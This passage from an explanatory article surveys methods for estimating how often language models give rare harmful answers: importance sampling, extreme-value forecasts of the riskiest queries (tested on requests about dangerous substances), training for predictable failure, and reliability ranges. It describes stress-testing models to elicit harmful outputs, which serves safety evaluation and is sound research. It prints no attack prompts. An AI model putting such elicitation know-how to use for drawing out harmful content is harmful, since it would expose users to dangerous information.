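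An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and there were so many answers that even rare mistakes could affect the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would flag 63% of the requests. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 answers from that model. False alarms therefore probably explain only a small part of Llama's result, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers.

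Sampling 10,000 answers per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the change raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The answer will then appear about 50 times in 500 samples, each time with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate of its original probability is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results.

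### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger number. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Q(n) is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often lie near a straight line:

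ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

Rearranging this gives the forecast,

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

For example, a developer might test 1,000 queries and find that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 when the fraction of queries falls tenfold, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold fall. For these figures, a is −3.32 and b is −14.28.

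| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |

A test with one answer per query would almost certainly show no failure. Yet among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect the riskiest to produce the unwanted output about 10% of the time. This forecast depends heavily on the highest scores. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%.

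Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, a set 10 to 900 times as large. In most experiments, they used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

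The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones. The paper gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

| Forecast | Straight line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability: typical error | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Highest elicitation probability: share of forecasts too low | 34% | 72% |
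| Share of queries above a risk threshold: typical error | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |

The straight line is clearly better, but its average error of 47-fold is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000. A developer with a single forecast can't easily tell which group it belongs to.

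Underestimating the risk of rare failures is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily. In the paper's experiments on small models, one method was often best when both kinds of error counted equally, but methods that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily.

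Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test, sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts of when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time. No experiment came close to the billions of queries a day that the most popular models receive. They expect the trend to continue that far but could not afford to check.

### When the test misses a rare kind of query

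The forecast depends on the riskiest queries in use being similar to the riskiest ones in the test. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses an unusual format that often makes the model fail. A random test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, but a million queries in use would contain about 200. If the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

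Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. This example was chosen to illustrate a large error. But both groups came from a random split of the same collection, and the second was only about eight times larger, so the method can fail badly even when the users don't change.

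They also analysed the causes of the error. Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. If the true tail curves away from a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test is missing a rare kind of query, the forecast will be too low.

A model's responses to common queries cannot reveal how it will respond to rare ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test group and a large deployment group, measure the forecast error and adjust the model to reduce it. The adjustments can only lower risk scores, which keeps the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

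In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold, and so the error itself about eightfold. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training aimed directly at that risk. A gentler version of the training, applied to a small model on the toxic prompts, reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. But the large training set must contain the rare inputs, because a type of query missing from it could still cause failures that are not included in the forecast.

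### Reliability as a range

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives reliability as a range, because a single estimate can hide how much it depends on assumptions. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, for a stated mix of tasks. Its method, HIP-LLM, starts from a set of reasonable prior beliefs instead of just one and reports the lowest and highest results.

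A simple version treats prior beliefs as imaginary test results. Suppose a model fails three of ten tasks, and the developer adds one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes. The estimated failure rate then ranges from 4/14 to 6/14 (29% to 43%). The paper has an equivalent example with coin tosses but gives too narrow a range, 31% to 38%.

With 300 failures in 1,000 tasks, the range shrinks to almost exactly 30%, because the data outweigh the prior beliefs. But with no failures in 10,000 tasks, the range runs from 1 to 3 failures in 10,004 tasks. Further tests without failures lower both ends, but the upper end remains three times the lower one, so the prior beliefs still matter however long the clean record is.

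Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the full method to four models, using programming and reading comprehension benchmarks. In their curves, the probability of success is about 0.80 to 0.87 for one task and falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. The ranges widen up to about six tasks and then narrow.

If tasks are independent and equally difficult, the chance of completing all of them is the success rate for one task raised to the number of tasks. If that rate is between 80% and 87%, the chance of completing five tasks is between 33% and 50%, and the chance of completing twenty is between 1% and 6%. The range is wider for five tasks than for one, and it narrows by twenty only because at least one failure is nearly certain by then.

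The shape of the curves is more trustworthy than their exact values. The paper's accuracy figures and task mix imply a success rate of about 68% for GPT-4o on a single task, but its curve starts well above that. The method also assumes that every task begins in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents that carry memory between tasks.

### When users, tools or the model change

Changing the mix of tasks can change a model's reliability. In tests by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two. The table shows how the chance of getting ten answers right in a row depends on the share of questions from the harder benchmark, assuming the answers are independent.

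| | 10% harder questions | 90% harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 19% |

A developer can calculate this effect in advance by testing the model on each type of task separately and estimating how often users will request each type. The calculation does not work for untested types of task.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in actual use, but that estimates across a set of queries can predict average and worst-case harm on new ones. These forecasts require the tested queries to resemble the new ones.

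Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes between testing and use. They warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and users may find new uses for it as its abilities improve. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and using current queries to update the forecast. This could detect a gradual rise in risk, but a new kind of attack might succeed before it affected the forecast.

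Changes to the model or its tools are harder to allow for. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures. Pan and colleagues take the same view of updates to AI systems. They recommend listing, with each reliability claim, the conditions under which it holds and the changes that will require new tests. For an agent, those conditions include its tools, permissions and stored memory as well as the model.
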